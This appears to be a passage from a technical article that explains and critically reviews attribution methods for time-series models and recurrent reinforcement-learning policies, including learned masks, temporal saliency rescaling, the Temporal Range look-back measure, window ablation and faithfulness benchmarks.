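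$$m = \min(1, \max(0, \mu + \epsilon)),$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise present only during optimisation. A gate well above 1 or well below 0 gives the same result despite the noise, so the gates tend to settle fully open or fully shut. The optimiser pays for the expected number of open gates. A small additional network for each feature adjusts $\mu$ according to the trend in the series, so that the mask tends to select continuous stretches instead of scattered points.

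One test used artificial functions of 50 features over 50 time steps, in which only a few time steps affected the output. Every method had a precision of about 1, meaning that nearly everything it highlighted was relevant. But recall, the share of relevant entries found, was 0.97 for ContraLSP, 0.88 for Extrmask and 0.13 for integrated gradients.

The poor result for integrated gradients partly reflects how recall is measured. These functions add up the squares of the relevant inputs. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each relevant input a score equal to its square, so the scores add up exactly to the output. But relevant inputs with values near zero get low scores, and the recall measure counts them as mostly missed. A mask that marks every relevant input with a 1 does better on this measure, even though it doesn't show how much each input contributed.

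On two artificial classification tasks with GRU networks, ContraLSP reached recalls of 0.80 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 and 0.34 for integrated gradients. Removing the contrastive fill lowered precision only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97 on one task and from 0.90 to 0.88 on the other. Removing the trend adjustment lowered it more, to 0.92 and 0.77. Most of the benefit on these tasks seems to come from selecting continuous stretches.

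ContraLSP is also sensitive to its settings. On one task, reducing the weight of the contrastive term from 2 to 0.1 lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.01. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for the artificial tasks by comparing results with the known answer, which a user explaining a trained policy wouldn't have. None of their tests used a policy. To apply the method to one, a user would have to compare commands or action probabilities instead of class probabilities.

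### A second network that finds influential frames

Optimising a new mask for every decision would be slow over a whole episode. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second network that produces each mask in one pass. The policies they explain play Atari games. Each policy receives the last four screens together and processes them with convolutional layers and a GRU. The second network reuses the policy's convolutional layers, with their weights fixed, and learns only the layers that turn their output into a mask over the four screens.

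For training, they recorded 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each and minimised

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[D\big(\pi(x_t\odot m_t),\,\pi(x_t)\big) + \alpha\,\big|v(x_t\odot m_t)-v(x_t)\big|\Big] + \beta\sum_t \lVert m_t\rVert_1$$

Here, $x_t$ is the stack of four screens, $m_t$ is its mask, $\pi$ gives the action probabilities, $v$ is the value estimate, and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The terms in square brackets require the policy to behave on the masked screens as it did on the originals. The last term penalises the total size of the masks, and the weight $\beta$ sets how sparse they become. The discount $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

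Shi and colleagues call the selected features causal, after Granger causality, in which one series causes another if it helps to predict it. Their definition compares the policy's actions with the optimal ones, but these are unknown, so they derive an upper bound that compares the policy's actions on masked screens with its original actions. In practice, the mask shows what is enough to reproduce the policy's behaviour. Multiplying by the mask also fills hidden areas with black, and the objective doesn't stop the second network from producing an unnatural picture that happens to trigger the right action.

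In the racing game Enduro, the masks highlight other cars in the two newest screens and highlight the same cars more faintly in older ones. To compare methods, Shi and colleagues trained new policies that saw only the pixels each method selected. In Enduro, these policies scored 2,903 with the new method's pixels, 2,369 with SARFA's, 1,741 with those from Greydanus and colleagues' score and 819 with those from gradients. This shows that the selected pixels are good for learning the game, but it is weaker evidence about the original policy, because a new policy can learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

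For their tests on frames, the researchers did use the original policy. They blacked out parts of chosen screens in the stack while the policy played and measured its return. Hiding any one of the three older screens made no obvious difference, and hiding all three lowered the return without ruining the policy. Hiding the newest three, or all four, brought the policy close to collapse. An older screen can therefore look irrelevant when removed alone, because the others supply the same information. When the researchers trained new masks for the altered inputs, the highlights moved to the screens still visible.

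In these tests, hiding the newest position in the stack throughout an episode delays the policy's view by one step, because the newest screen at one decision is the second newest at the next. Hiding the newest three positions delays it by three steps. The drop in return may therefore come partly from the policy reacting late, as well as from the importance of the hidden screens. The masks also cover only the four screens in the stack, so older information that reaches the decision through the GRU gets no separate score.

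### A benchmark where the answer is known

A robot's recordings don't show which inputs its policy relied on. Ismail and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem with 70 artificial datasets. Each series has 50 features and 50 time steps of random data from one of seven processes, such as plain noise or noisy oscillations. In most datasets, the class determines whether a block of values is raised or lowered, as in the input-cell attention experiments. The block may be large, small, moving, or confined to a few time steps or a few features. In the remaining datasets, the block's position identifies the class. The benchmark also includes images of handwritten digits, treating one axis as time.

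They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent. They then applied ten attribution methods, including plain and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, removal of single inputs and sampled Shapley values.

Removal tests usually delete a fixed number of top-ranked inputs. Ismail and colleagues instead deleted the inputs that made up a given share of the saliency map's total score, because scores drop steeply from one rank to the next. They filled the gaps with new samples from the random process that generated the data. This is better than using zeros, although a series with half its block replaced still differs from anything in training.

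They weighted precision and recall by score. Suppose a map highlights an informative input with a score of 4 and an uninformative one with a score of 3, and leaves out an informative input with a score of 1. Its precision is 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57, and its recall is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

No attribution method was clearly better than the others, and the choice of network had a larger effect than the choice of method. For the plain LSTM, deleting top-ranked inputs reduced accuracy much as deleting randomly ranked ones did. A steep fall in accuracy didn't indicate a good map either, since the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

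The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature within them, so recall over features was very high and precision very low. Ismail and colleagues describe this as conflating time with features. To test it, they reshaped the digit images. A temporal convolutional network gave clear maps when it read an image as one feature over 784 steps, but the maps were harder to interpret with two features over 392 steps or 28 features over 28 steps. An ordinary image network, which treats both axes alike, also gave clear maps.

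They leave the exact mechanism open. It may partly be that a network's first layer combines the features at each step. If a single filter sums them with fixed weights $w_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ at step $t$ is $g_t w_i$, where $g_t$ is the same for every feature. A large $g_t$ then highlights all features with sizeable weights, including any that carry no information at that step. Networks with many filters are less constrained, so this can't be the whole explanation.

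The pattern suggests that, for a policy, claims such as "it used the ball's height 30 milliseconds ago" need more caution than claims such as "it used something from 30 milliseconds ago". But the pattern may not hold for a robot's policy, because these networks were classifiers with mostly independent noise in their features, while a robot's joint angles and ball positions are strongly related.

Mercier and colleagues compared twelve methods on six datasets, using a convolutional classifier based on AlexNet and 100 test samples per dataset. No method was best on every measure. In one test, they started from all zeros and restored inputs in the order of importance each method gave, until 90 per cent of the predictions matched the originals. On engine-noise recordings, this took 70 per cent of the inputs with integrated gradients and 44 per cent with a method that removes single inputs. On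 gesture recordings, it took 12 per cent with integrated gradients and 26 per cent with single-input removal.

Three of the six datasets have only one feature, so they can't show whether a method separates features from time. Replacing an input with a baseline and replacing it with a value from another series gave identical percentages in all 18 comparisons, which would be unlikely if the two procedures had really differed. On a dataset of rare anomalies, all twelve methods needed just 1 per cent of the inputs, possibly because most samples are normal and the network already classifies an empty series as normal.

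### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods located time steps better than features, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately and multiplying the results. Temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map.
2. For each time step, set all its features to zero and compute the map again. The sum of the absolute changes over the whole map is the step's time score.
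3. For each time step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and compute the map again. The sum of the absolute changes is the feature score.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score. Steps below the threshold get zero.

Step 3 of the published algorithm is ambiguous. The wording refers to one feature at one time step, but the notation sets that feature to zero at every time step. The example below follows the wording.

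Suppose a network takes two features, $a$ and $b$, over three steps and outputs $\tfrac12\sum_t (a_t+b_t)^2$. At step $t$, the gradient is $a_t + b_t$ for both features, so the gradient map can't distinguish them.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $a$ | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Input $b$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, same for $a$ and $b$ | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Time score | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
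| Feature score of $a$ | – | 4.0 | – |
| Feature score of $b$ | – | 0.4 | – |
| Rescaled score of $a$ | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Rescaled score of $b$ | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

Setting both inputs at step 2 to zero lowers both of that step's gradients from 2.2 to 0, which gives a time score of 4.4. Setting only $a$ to zero lowers both gradients to 0.2, a total change of 4.0, while setting only $b$ to zero lowers them to 2.0, a change of 0.4. The rescaled map therefore scores $a$ ten times higher than $b$, whereas the gradient map scored them equally. Multiplying each gradient by its input would have given the same ratio without any extra maps, though integrated gradients also uses the input's value and still had problems in the benchmark.

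The method measures changes in the map rather than the output, so it can fail badly with plain gradients. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradients never change, so every rescaled score is zero. This would happen with the earlier example network, which computes the ball's velocity by subtracting two positions, even though its output depends entirely on those two positions.

Ismail and colleagues report these results for the temporal convolutional network, as areas under the precision and recall curves:

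| Map | Precision, fixed block | Recall, fixed block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, was the most precise unrescaled method in this comparison. Rescaling improves on it, but the precision is still low. More than 35 per cent of the entries in the normal-sized blocks are informative, so a map that highlighted entries at random would place over a third of its score on informative entries. An area under a curve isn't quite the same quantity as this share, but a user should still expect many of the highlighted entries to be wrong. Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad, possibly because the added noise changes the map from one run to the next.

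The method requires about $T + kN$ maps, where $T$ is the number of time steps, $N$ the number of features and $k$ the number of steps above the threshold. A series of 50 steps and 50 features requires 2,550 maps if every step passes and 300 if five do. One joint of the table-tennis policy requires 96 maps if every step passes and 30 if two do. Scoring features in groups reduces the number further.

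A faster variant computes only $T + N$ maps, 19 for the table-tennis policy, because it sets each feature to zero throughout the window and gives that feature one score for all time steps. This brings back some of the conflation that rescaling is meant to remove. If a command depends on the ball's position at lag 5 and the arm's position at lag 0, the variant also gives high scores to the ball at lag 0 and the arm at lag 5, which the command doesn't depend on.

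## Measuring how far back a policy looks

An attribution map of a long history can contain hundreds of scores, which makes it hard to compare two policies or to decide how much history a policy needs. Combining the scores of all features at each time step gives one number per lag, and these numbers form the influence profile. For a policy that outputs the observation from three steps ago, the profile should have a single peak at lag 3. The average lag, weighted by the profile, summarises how far back the policy looks. We can check this number by removing the older history and seeing whether the policy still performs as well.

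### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call their version of this average Temporal Range. They reduce each Jacobian block $J_{s,t}$ from the section on gradients to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a policy's final output has a block of norm 3 at lag 1, a block of norm 1 at lag 5 and zeros elsewhere, the average lag is $(3\times 1 + 1\times 5)/4 = 2$ steps.

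For a linear policy, two rules lead to this formula and no other:

- If the output depends only on the observation from $k$ steps ago, the score is $k$.
- If two parts of the output depend on different time steps, the score of their sum is the average of their scores, weighted by their magnitudes.

*On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar formula for distances across a graph, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues adapted it to time. As printed in both papers, the second rule weights the parts only by their multipliers, so it gives different answers for the same policy depending on whether a factor of 2 is counted as part of the multiplier or as part of what it multiplies. The parts therefore need equal magnitudes before the rule is applied.

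Multiplying all the inputs or all the outputs by the same constant leaves the average lag unchanged, but changing the units of one feature can change it. For a nonlinear policy, the formula applies to the gradients at one history, so it can miss information that the policy stored through a saturated gate.

These rules cover only a policy with a single output at the end of the sequence. Most policies act at every step, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues average each observation's influence over all the outputs that follow it:

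$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\lVert J_{s,t}\rVert, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the sequence, which is 32 in their experiments. They say the formula needs one backward pass per sequence, but a backward pass computes the gradient of only one number. With two action scores at each step, the formula needs about 60 passes, which can run in parallel.

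### Scores for four kinds of memory

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using four kinds of memory: the LSTM, the GRU, LEM (Long Expressive Memory, a recurrent network designed to keep gradients stable over long sequences), and LinOSS (a state-space model). The tasks included ordinary CartPole, where each observation shows the full state; the stateless version, which hides the positions; and RepeatFirst, which rewards the agent for outputting the first value it saw.

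| Temporal Range, in steps | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Stateless CartPole with noise | 12.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| RepeatFirst | 17.8 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 21.2 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues state in their abstract that the range remains small in fully observed control. On CartPole, only the GRU's result fits that claim, as the other three networks had ranges of about 10 or more. All four networks played the game well, with returns between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their discussion, the researchers interpret the high ranges as a sign that LEM and the LSTM use a longer history than the task requires.

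The scores for RepeatFirst, by contrast, look too low. If the 32 steps start at the beginning of an episode, a policy that depends only on the first value should score 31. The LSTM got a perfect return but scored 12.5, possibly because a saturated gate shrank the gradient with respect to the first value. The GRU's score of 3.7 is easier to explain, since its return was only 0.36 and it had evidently not learned to remember the value.

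### Why a perfect Copy-1 policy doesn't score 1

In Copy-$k$, the agent has to output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago, so the correct look-back is known. The scores rise with $k$, from 8.4 on Copy-1 to 12.2 on Copy-10 for the GRU and from 10.6 to 16.6 for LEM. But on Copy-1, the average error was between 7 and 11 steps, depending on the network.

The formula itself could cause most of this error. It averages an observation's influence over all later outputs but measures the lag from the end of the sequence. For example, in a perfect Copy-1 policy that produces an output at every step, the first observation affects only the second output, one step later, but the formula gives this influence a lag of 31. The second observation gets a lag of 30, and so on.

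The result is easy to calculate, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't do so. If every block that isn't zero has norm 1, each weight is $w_t = 1/(T-t)$. The numerator then adds up $T-1$ ones, and the denominator is the harmonic number $H_{T-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T-1}$:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{T-1}{H_{T-1}} = \frac{31}{4.03} \approx 7.7 \quad\text{for } T = 32$$

With only the final output's gradients, the one nonzero weight is at lag 1, and the score is exactly 1. For larger $k$, the same calculation gives $(T-k)/(H_{T-1}-H_{k-1})$.

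| | Perfect policy, final output only | Perfect policy, published formula | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Copy-3 | 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Copy-5 | 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Copy-10 | 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

The GRU played Copy-1 almost perfectly, with a return of 0.98, and its score of 8.4 is close to the calculated 7.7. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point to the agreement between its Copy-10 score of 12.2 and the true lag of 10, but its return on Copy-10 was only 0.47, and a perfect policy would have scored 18.4 by the published formula.

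An appendix to their paper derives a score of exactly $k$ for Copy-$k$, which seems to contradict this calculation. The derivation sets every output before the last one to zero, which removes the averaging, but the policies in the experiments had to act throughout the episode. Morad and colleagues describe the equivalent POPGym task as one where the agent earns its reward by repeating, at each time $t$, the observation from $k$ steps earlier.

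Another experiment by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, which replaced the average over later outputs with the maximum, gives independent support. If a policy is most sensitive at lag 1, and equally so at every step, the maximum gives every observation the same weight, and the score is the plain average of the lags from 1 to 31, which is 16. The published scores with the maximum are between 15.5 and 16.0 for Copy-1 and between 16.0 and 16.4 for CartPole. Since 16 is half the length of the sequence, the clustering doesn't need the explanation they suggest, that the largest norm tends to be similar across tasks.

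The calculation doesn't explain why the GRU scored below 7.7 on CartPole, Stateless CartPole and RepeatFirst. A policy with the same sensitivities at every output step can't score that low, because its profile is a mixture of single lags that each score at least 7.7. The GRU's late outputs may have been far more sensitive than its early ones, but that would normally lower the score that uses the maximum too, and that score was 16.1 on CartPole. So even the score of 1.9, which fits the abstract, lacks a clear explanation.

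The formula also leaves out the current observation, because it counts only outputs that come after each observation. If a CartPole policy had a sensitivity of 99 to the current observation and 1 to the observation ten steps ago, its average lag would be 0.1 with the current observation included and 10 without it.

Measuring the lag from each output avoids the problem with Copy-$k$. Bamberger and colleagues do this for graphs. They compute each output's range using only the influences that reach that output, then average over outputs. For a temporal policy, we can treat many moments in turn as the final step, include lag 0, and average the profiles.

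### Is the long look-back on CartPole real?

Correcting the formula would probably lower the CartPole scores, but some of the look-back may be real. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, computed a similar profile using only the final output's gradients and included the current observation. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten games, each with a fully observed and a partially observed version. In the fully observed version, the current screen contains everything that matters for future reward, and a connection that bypassed the memory let the agents ignore the past. Even so, screens from the first two thirds of an episode accounted for a substantial share of the influence on the value estimates. Old screens also influenced policies trained with PPO.

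Wang and colleagues then added noise to a single past frame in their version of CartPole, instead of relying on gradients. The noise could still change the chosen action 50 or 100 steps later. A CartPole policy can therefore depend on old observations that it doesn't need. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose penalising this dependence during training.

In a partially observed task, a long look-back can be useful even when the task appears to need only recent observations. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that must infer a hidden state from noisy observations. If the state changes in a fully predictable way, the best memory adds up the evidence from all observations without discounting older ones. If the state sometimes changes at random, their memory keeps a fraction $1-\delta$ of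 the old evidence at each step. Over a long history, the average lag of that evidence is $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 9 steps for $\delta = 0.1$ and 99 for $\delta = 0.01$. The more predictable the environment, the more slowly the memory should discount old evidence. A high look-back score on a noisy task therefore does not by itself show that the policy looks back further than is useful.

### Policies that block gradients

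Users can't compute gradients for some policies, for instance when they can only send observations and receive actions. For these, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues train a small LEM policy on the same task and compute its Temporal Range instead. The result describes the proxy, which may use its memory very differently from the original policy. On CartPole, the LEM and GRU policies both had returns of about 0.99, but the LEM policy's range was five times as long, so a LEM proxy would have been a poor guide to how far back the GRU policy looked.

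In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) used recorded behaviour instead of a proxy. They estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For lag $i$, the estimate measures how much the record from $i$ steps ago adds to a prediction of the current action once everything more recent is known. To rule out chance results, they repeated the estimate 100 times with random actions in place of the real ones. They applied this method to Deep Q-Network policies for 49 Atari games, with 10,000 recorded games per policy, and found that how much the older screens added varied widely between games.

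The sum over past steps is a lower bound on the memory that any agent would need to behave this way. It doesn't measure which past inputs a particular network uses. If a robot's latest joint positions are enough to predict its earlier ones, the earlier ones add no information, even if the network relies on them. The method also requires observations and actions that take a limited number of values, so it doesn't directly suit a robot with continuous sensors.

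### Checking the answer with window ablation

Window ablation tests how much history the policy needs to perform well. Before each action, the user resets the network's memory and feeds in only the last $m$ observations. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recorded the return for windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 observations.

The answer is again known for Copy-$k$, because a policy's input must span $k+1$ observations to include the one it has to copy. The table below gives the window with the highest return for each network.

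| | Observations needed | Shortest tested window that is enough | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy-3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Copy-5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy-10 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In 12 of the 16 cases, the best window was the shortest one that could have worked, even though several of these policies played badly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recommend a window one step longer than the Temporal Range, rounded up. For Copy-1, this rule gives 10 to 14 observations, depending on the network, but two are enough.

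On CartPole, the GRU did equally well with every window. The LSTM did best with a single observation, despite a Temporal Range of 9.6. Older observations may really have influenced the LSTM, as its gradients suggest, but it didn't need them to balance the pole. LEM's best return on RepeatFirst, a normalised score of 1.0, came from a window of one observation. After the first step, that window can't contain the first value, so the score must be due to something about the scaling or the evaluation rather than memory.

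Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues treat Temporal Range as an upper bound on the window a policy needs, but it is an average lag, and an average can't guarantee that bound. The earlier toy network calculates the ball's velocity from the newest and oldest of eight positions, with equal sensitivity to each. Its average lag is 3.5 steps, which suggests a window of five observations, but it needs a window of eight. The full profile of sensitivity by lag would show the second peak at lag 7. In the Copy tasks, the recommended windows are long enough partly because the published formula overstates the lag.

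They also tested the recommended window length on larger models. They computed the range on LEM networks with 128 hidden units, then ran 512-unit networks on windows of the recommended length and about half that length. The window lengths in the table come from their rule.

| | Continuous memory | Recommended window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless CartPole with noise | 0.47 | 0.95 (14 observations) | 0.64 (7) |
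| Copy-3 | 0.93 | 0.97 (14) | 0.84 (7) |
| Copy-10 | 0.56 | 0.98 (18) | 0.05 (9) |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the shorter windows lose critical information. That is true of Copy-10, where a window of nine observations doesn't reach back far enough. But Copy-3 needs only four observations, so the drop with a window of seven must have another cause.

The gains with the recommended window are also surprising, because a policy shouldn't normally play twice as well with less history. One possible cause is that the memory deteriorates over a long episode. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that unfamiliar observations do lasting damage to a memory that the agent never resets, and Wang and colleagues' noise experiments are consistent with this. Rebuilding the memory before each action would clear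 such damage. The continuous figures come from the end of training, so the results may also differ for other reasons, such as how the policy picked its actions.

### Separating lost information from an unfamiliar memory

The drop on Copy-3 could come from putting the policy in an unfamiliar memory state. A recurrent policy normally has a blank memory only at the start of an episode. Window ablation gives it a nearly blank memory mid-episode, which may never have occurred in training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest this as the reason some policies got worse on CartPole when given only the current observation. A fall in return therefore shows that the policy needed something from the older history, but it may have needed a familiar memory state rather than the content of any observation.

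Training methods that replay stretches of old episodes have a related problem, because the network needs a memory state to start each stretch from. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) lists several solutions, including starting from zero, storing the original state, and "burn-in", which builds up a realistic state by first feeding in some earlier observations. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) combines burn-in with stored states to make the starting state more accurate. A policy trained from zero states throughout should be less affected by a window ablation.

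Ordinary burn-in would defeat the purpose of the ablation by restoring the observations the test is meant to remove. We can instead start the window from a memory state saved in a different episode, at a similar point in the task. That state holds the wrong older information, but it is the kind of state the policy normally encounters. If the return drops with a blank memory and recovers with one from another episode, the policy probably needed a realistic state more than the missing observations. If the return drops with both, the missing information is the more likely cause, although a misleading memory can also lower the return.

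For a policy in use, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Compute the influence profile from single outputs at many moments, with lag 0 included, and note any distant peaks as well as the average.
2. Run window ablations, adding window lengths around the point where the return levels off. Powers of two alone can't distinguish a need for 9 observations from a need for 16.
3. Run the policy with its full memory on the same starting conditions, choosing actions in the same way.
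4. Repeat the shorter windows with borrowed memory states.
5. Feed recorded histories to both versions and compare their actions, because a policy can act differently without any change in its return.

If the attribution profile has a long tail but limiting the policy to a short window of observations changes neither its return nor its actions, the policy has little practical need for the older ones. A policy may also have a short profile but fail without its older history. One possible reason is a saturated memory. Replaying the history with an early observation changed can test for this.

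## Testing whether a map reflects the network

Replaying a history with one observation changed shows whether a policy depends on that observation. Comparing the results of many such tests with a map's scores shows whether the map is right. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) proposed six measures for judging attribution maps of time series and applied them to nine attribution methods in 729 experiments.

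Their networks label recordings rather than act in an environment. For classification, they trained a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) on six datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. For segmentation, where every time step gets its own label, they used motion and magnetic-field recordings of an electric screwdriver. The segmentation networks were U-Time, which is convolutional, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each recording forwards and backwards. A higher score is better on all six measures.

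### Randomising the weights

The sanity measure checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on back to the input, and computes a new map at each stage. For a network with $L$ layers, the score is

$$\text{Sanity} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathrm{SSIM}(M, M_i),$$

averaged over the dataset. $M$ is the original map, $M_i$ is the map after $i$ layers have random weights, and SSIM is a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical maps. A method fails if the network is reduced to guessing but its map hardly changes.

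*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test for image classifiers. The paper compared failing methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without any training. A second version of the test uses a network trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero when the network performed no better than chance, and only two methods fully passed both versions. In some cases, maps that looked much the same differed on a numerical similarity score, so the result can depend on how the tester measures similarity.

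Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result also depends on the data. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network has to use it and an untrained network may respond to it too. The two networks' maps can then look alike even if the attribution method works correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps from trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, the network has to tell whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. In another, each image contains two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation, a form of gradient map that discards negative values during the backward pass, had failed the original test. On the new tasks, its maps differed clearly between trained and untrained networks and highlighted the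 right object, and plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the network, but they suspect that the test is too weak to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

Löffler and colleagues reply that this objection doesn't undermine the idea behind the test. They agree that the test can't be the only basis for comparing methods and keep it as one of six. That is reasonable, but a low score on a particular dataset is still ambiguous. The method may be ignoring the network, or training may not have changed which parts of the input stand out.

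### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

Löffler and colleagues measure faithfulness in two ways. The Temporal Importance (TI) score replaces single inputs in order of their rank, starting with the highest, until it has replaced a fifth of them. The Temporal Sub-sequence (TS) score finds the time of the highest-ranked input and replaces a connected stretch around it. Both use average values from the data as replacements. If $p$ is the probability of the class being explained, the scores for one recording are

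$$\mathrm{TI} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} p(X'_l), \qquad \mathrm{TS} = p(X) - p(X'),$$

where $X$ is the original input, $X'_l$ is the input after $l$ replacements and $X'$ is the input without the stretch. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early, which brings TI closer to zero, and the drop measured by TS should be large.

In a toy example, a network reads eight time steps of one feature and gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. Replacing step 2 lowers the probability by 0.3, replacing any one of steps 5, 6 and 7 lowers it by 0.2, and replacing any other step has no effect. Map A ranks steps 2, 5 and 6 highest, in that order. Map B ranks steps 6, 5 and 7 highest. TI replaces three inputs, and TS replaces the top-ranked step and its immediate neighbours.

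| | Probability after 1, 2 and 3 replacements | TI | TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Random map, on average | 0.79, 0.68, 0.56 | −0.68 | 0.34 |

Map A has the better TI score and map B has the better TS score. Map A's ranking is the correct one, since step 2 has the largest effect of any single input. But step 2 is isolated, so replacing the steps around it as well doesn't increase the drop. Even a random map has a better TS score than map A on average, because a randomly placed stretch often overlaps the pattern at steps 5 to 7.

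TI has the opposite weakness. If a network responds to the largest of three similar neighbouring readings, replacing one or two of them has almost no effect. Löffler and colleagues recommend TS when the important features form connected stretches, and TI when they don't or when the user is unsure. In their tests, methods generally scored higher on TI than on TS, and they concluded that the maps identify single inputs better than long patterns. But TI is an average probability and TS is a drop in probability, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

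Both scores depend only on how the attributions rank the inputs, not on their sizes. Infidelity does use the sizes. It measures the error in using the map to predict how random changes to the input will change the output. In Mercier and colleagues' benchmark of classifiers, the methods differed little on infidelity, and on average the worst method's error was only 7.2 per cent above the best one's.

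### The random map that scored 0.57

Löffler and colleagues also scored a map of random numbers for the TCN on FordB, a dataset of engine-noise recordings. Its TI score was 0.57, which they call relatively high. Their published formula can't give a positive number, so 0.57 must be on some other scale, and it means little without the real methods' scores for comparison. The random map also passed the sanity test, because two sets of random numbers don't resemble each other, so it did well on both of the measures they recommend checking first. They take this as a sign that the other methods' faithfulness scores aren't entirely reliable, and leave the cause to future work.

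One possible cause is that unrealistic replacements, like the sudden jumps in the altered table-tennis history, disrupt the network's output wherever they occur. For example, replacing a random fifth of the 500 readings in a FordB recording scatters 100 average values along the curve.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a degradation score that controls for the effect of the replacements themselves. They replace inputs once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up, then subtract the average probability in the first run from the average in the second. In the toy example, map A scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, while a random map scores zero on average, however much the replacements lower the probability.

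With two classifier architectures on four UCR datasets, including FordB, plain gradients often had degradation scores near zero or below. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values, and removing single inputs usually did best. Löffler and colleagues, however, recommend plain gradients as one of two methods to keep for their TCN on FordB. The networks differ, so both results could be right, but the degradation score is the better evidence because it subtracts the effect of removing the least important inputs first.

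The class being explained also affects the score. For one network on FordB, the better methods scored well for recordings of one class and about zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suggest that the network associates certain replacement values with a class. If it associates an empty stretch with class 0, removing the evidence for class 0 won't lower that class's probability, even when the map marks the right evidence. To penalise this, they subtract half the difference between the two classes' scores from their average, so scores of 1 and 0 give an adjusted score of 0 instead of 0.5. With this adjustment, most of the better methods' scores on the two Ford datasets fell close to zero.

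In a follow-up experiment, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) added a shape such as a pulse or a wave to 150 steps of noise, so they knew where the signal was (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*). The shape was longer or stronger in class 1 than in class 0. Maps covered the shape better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six of them. Within a dataset and class, the correlation between coverage and the degradation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

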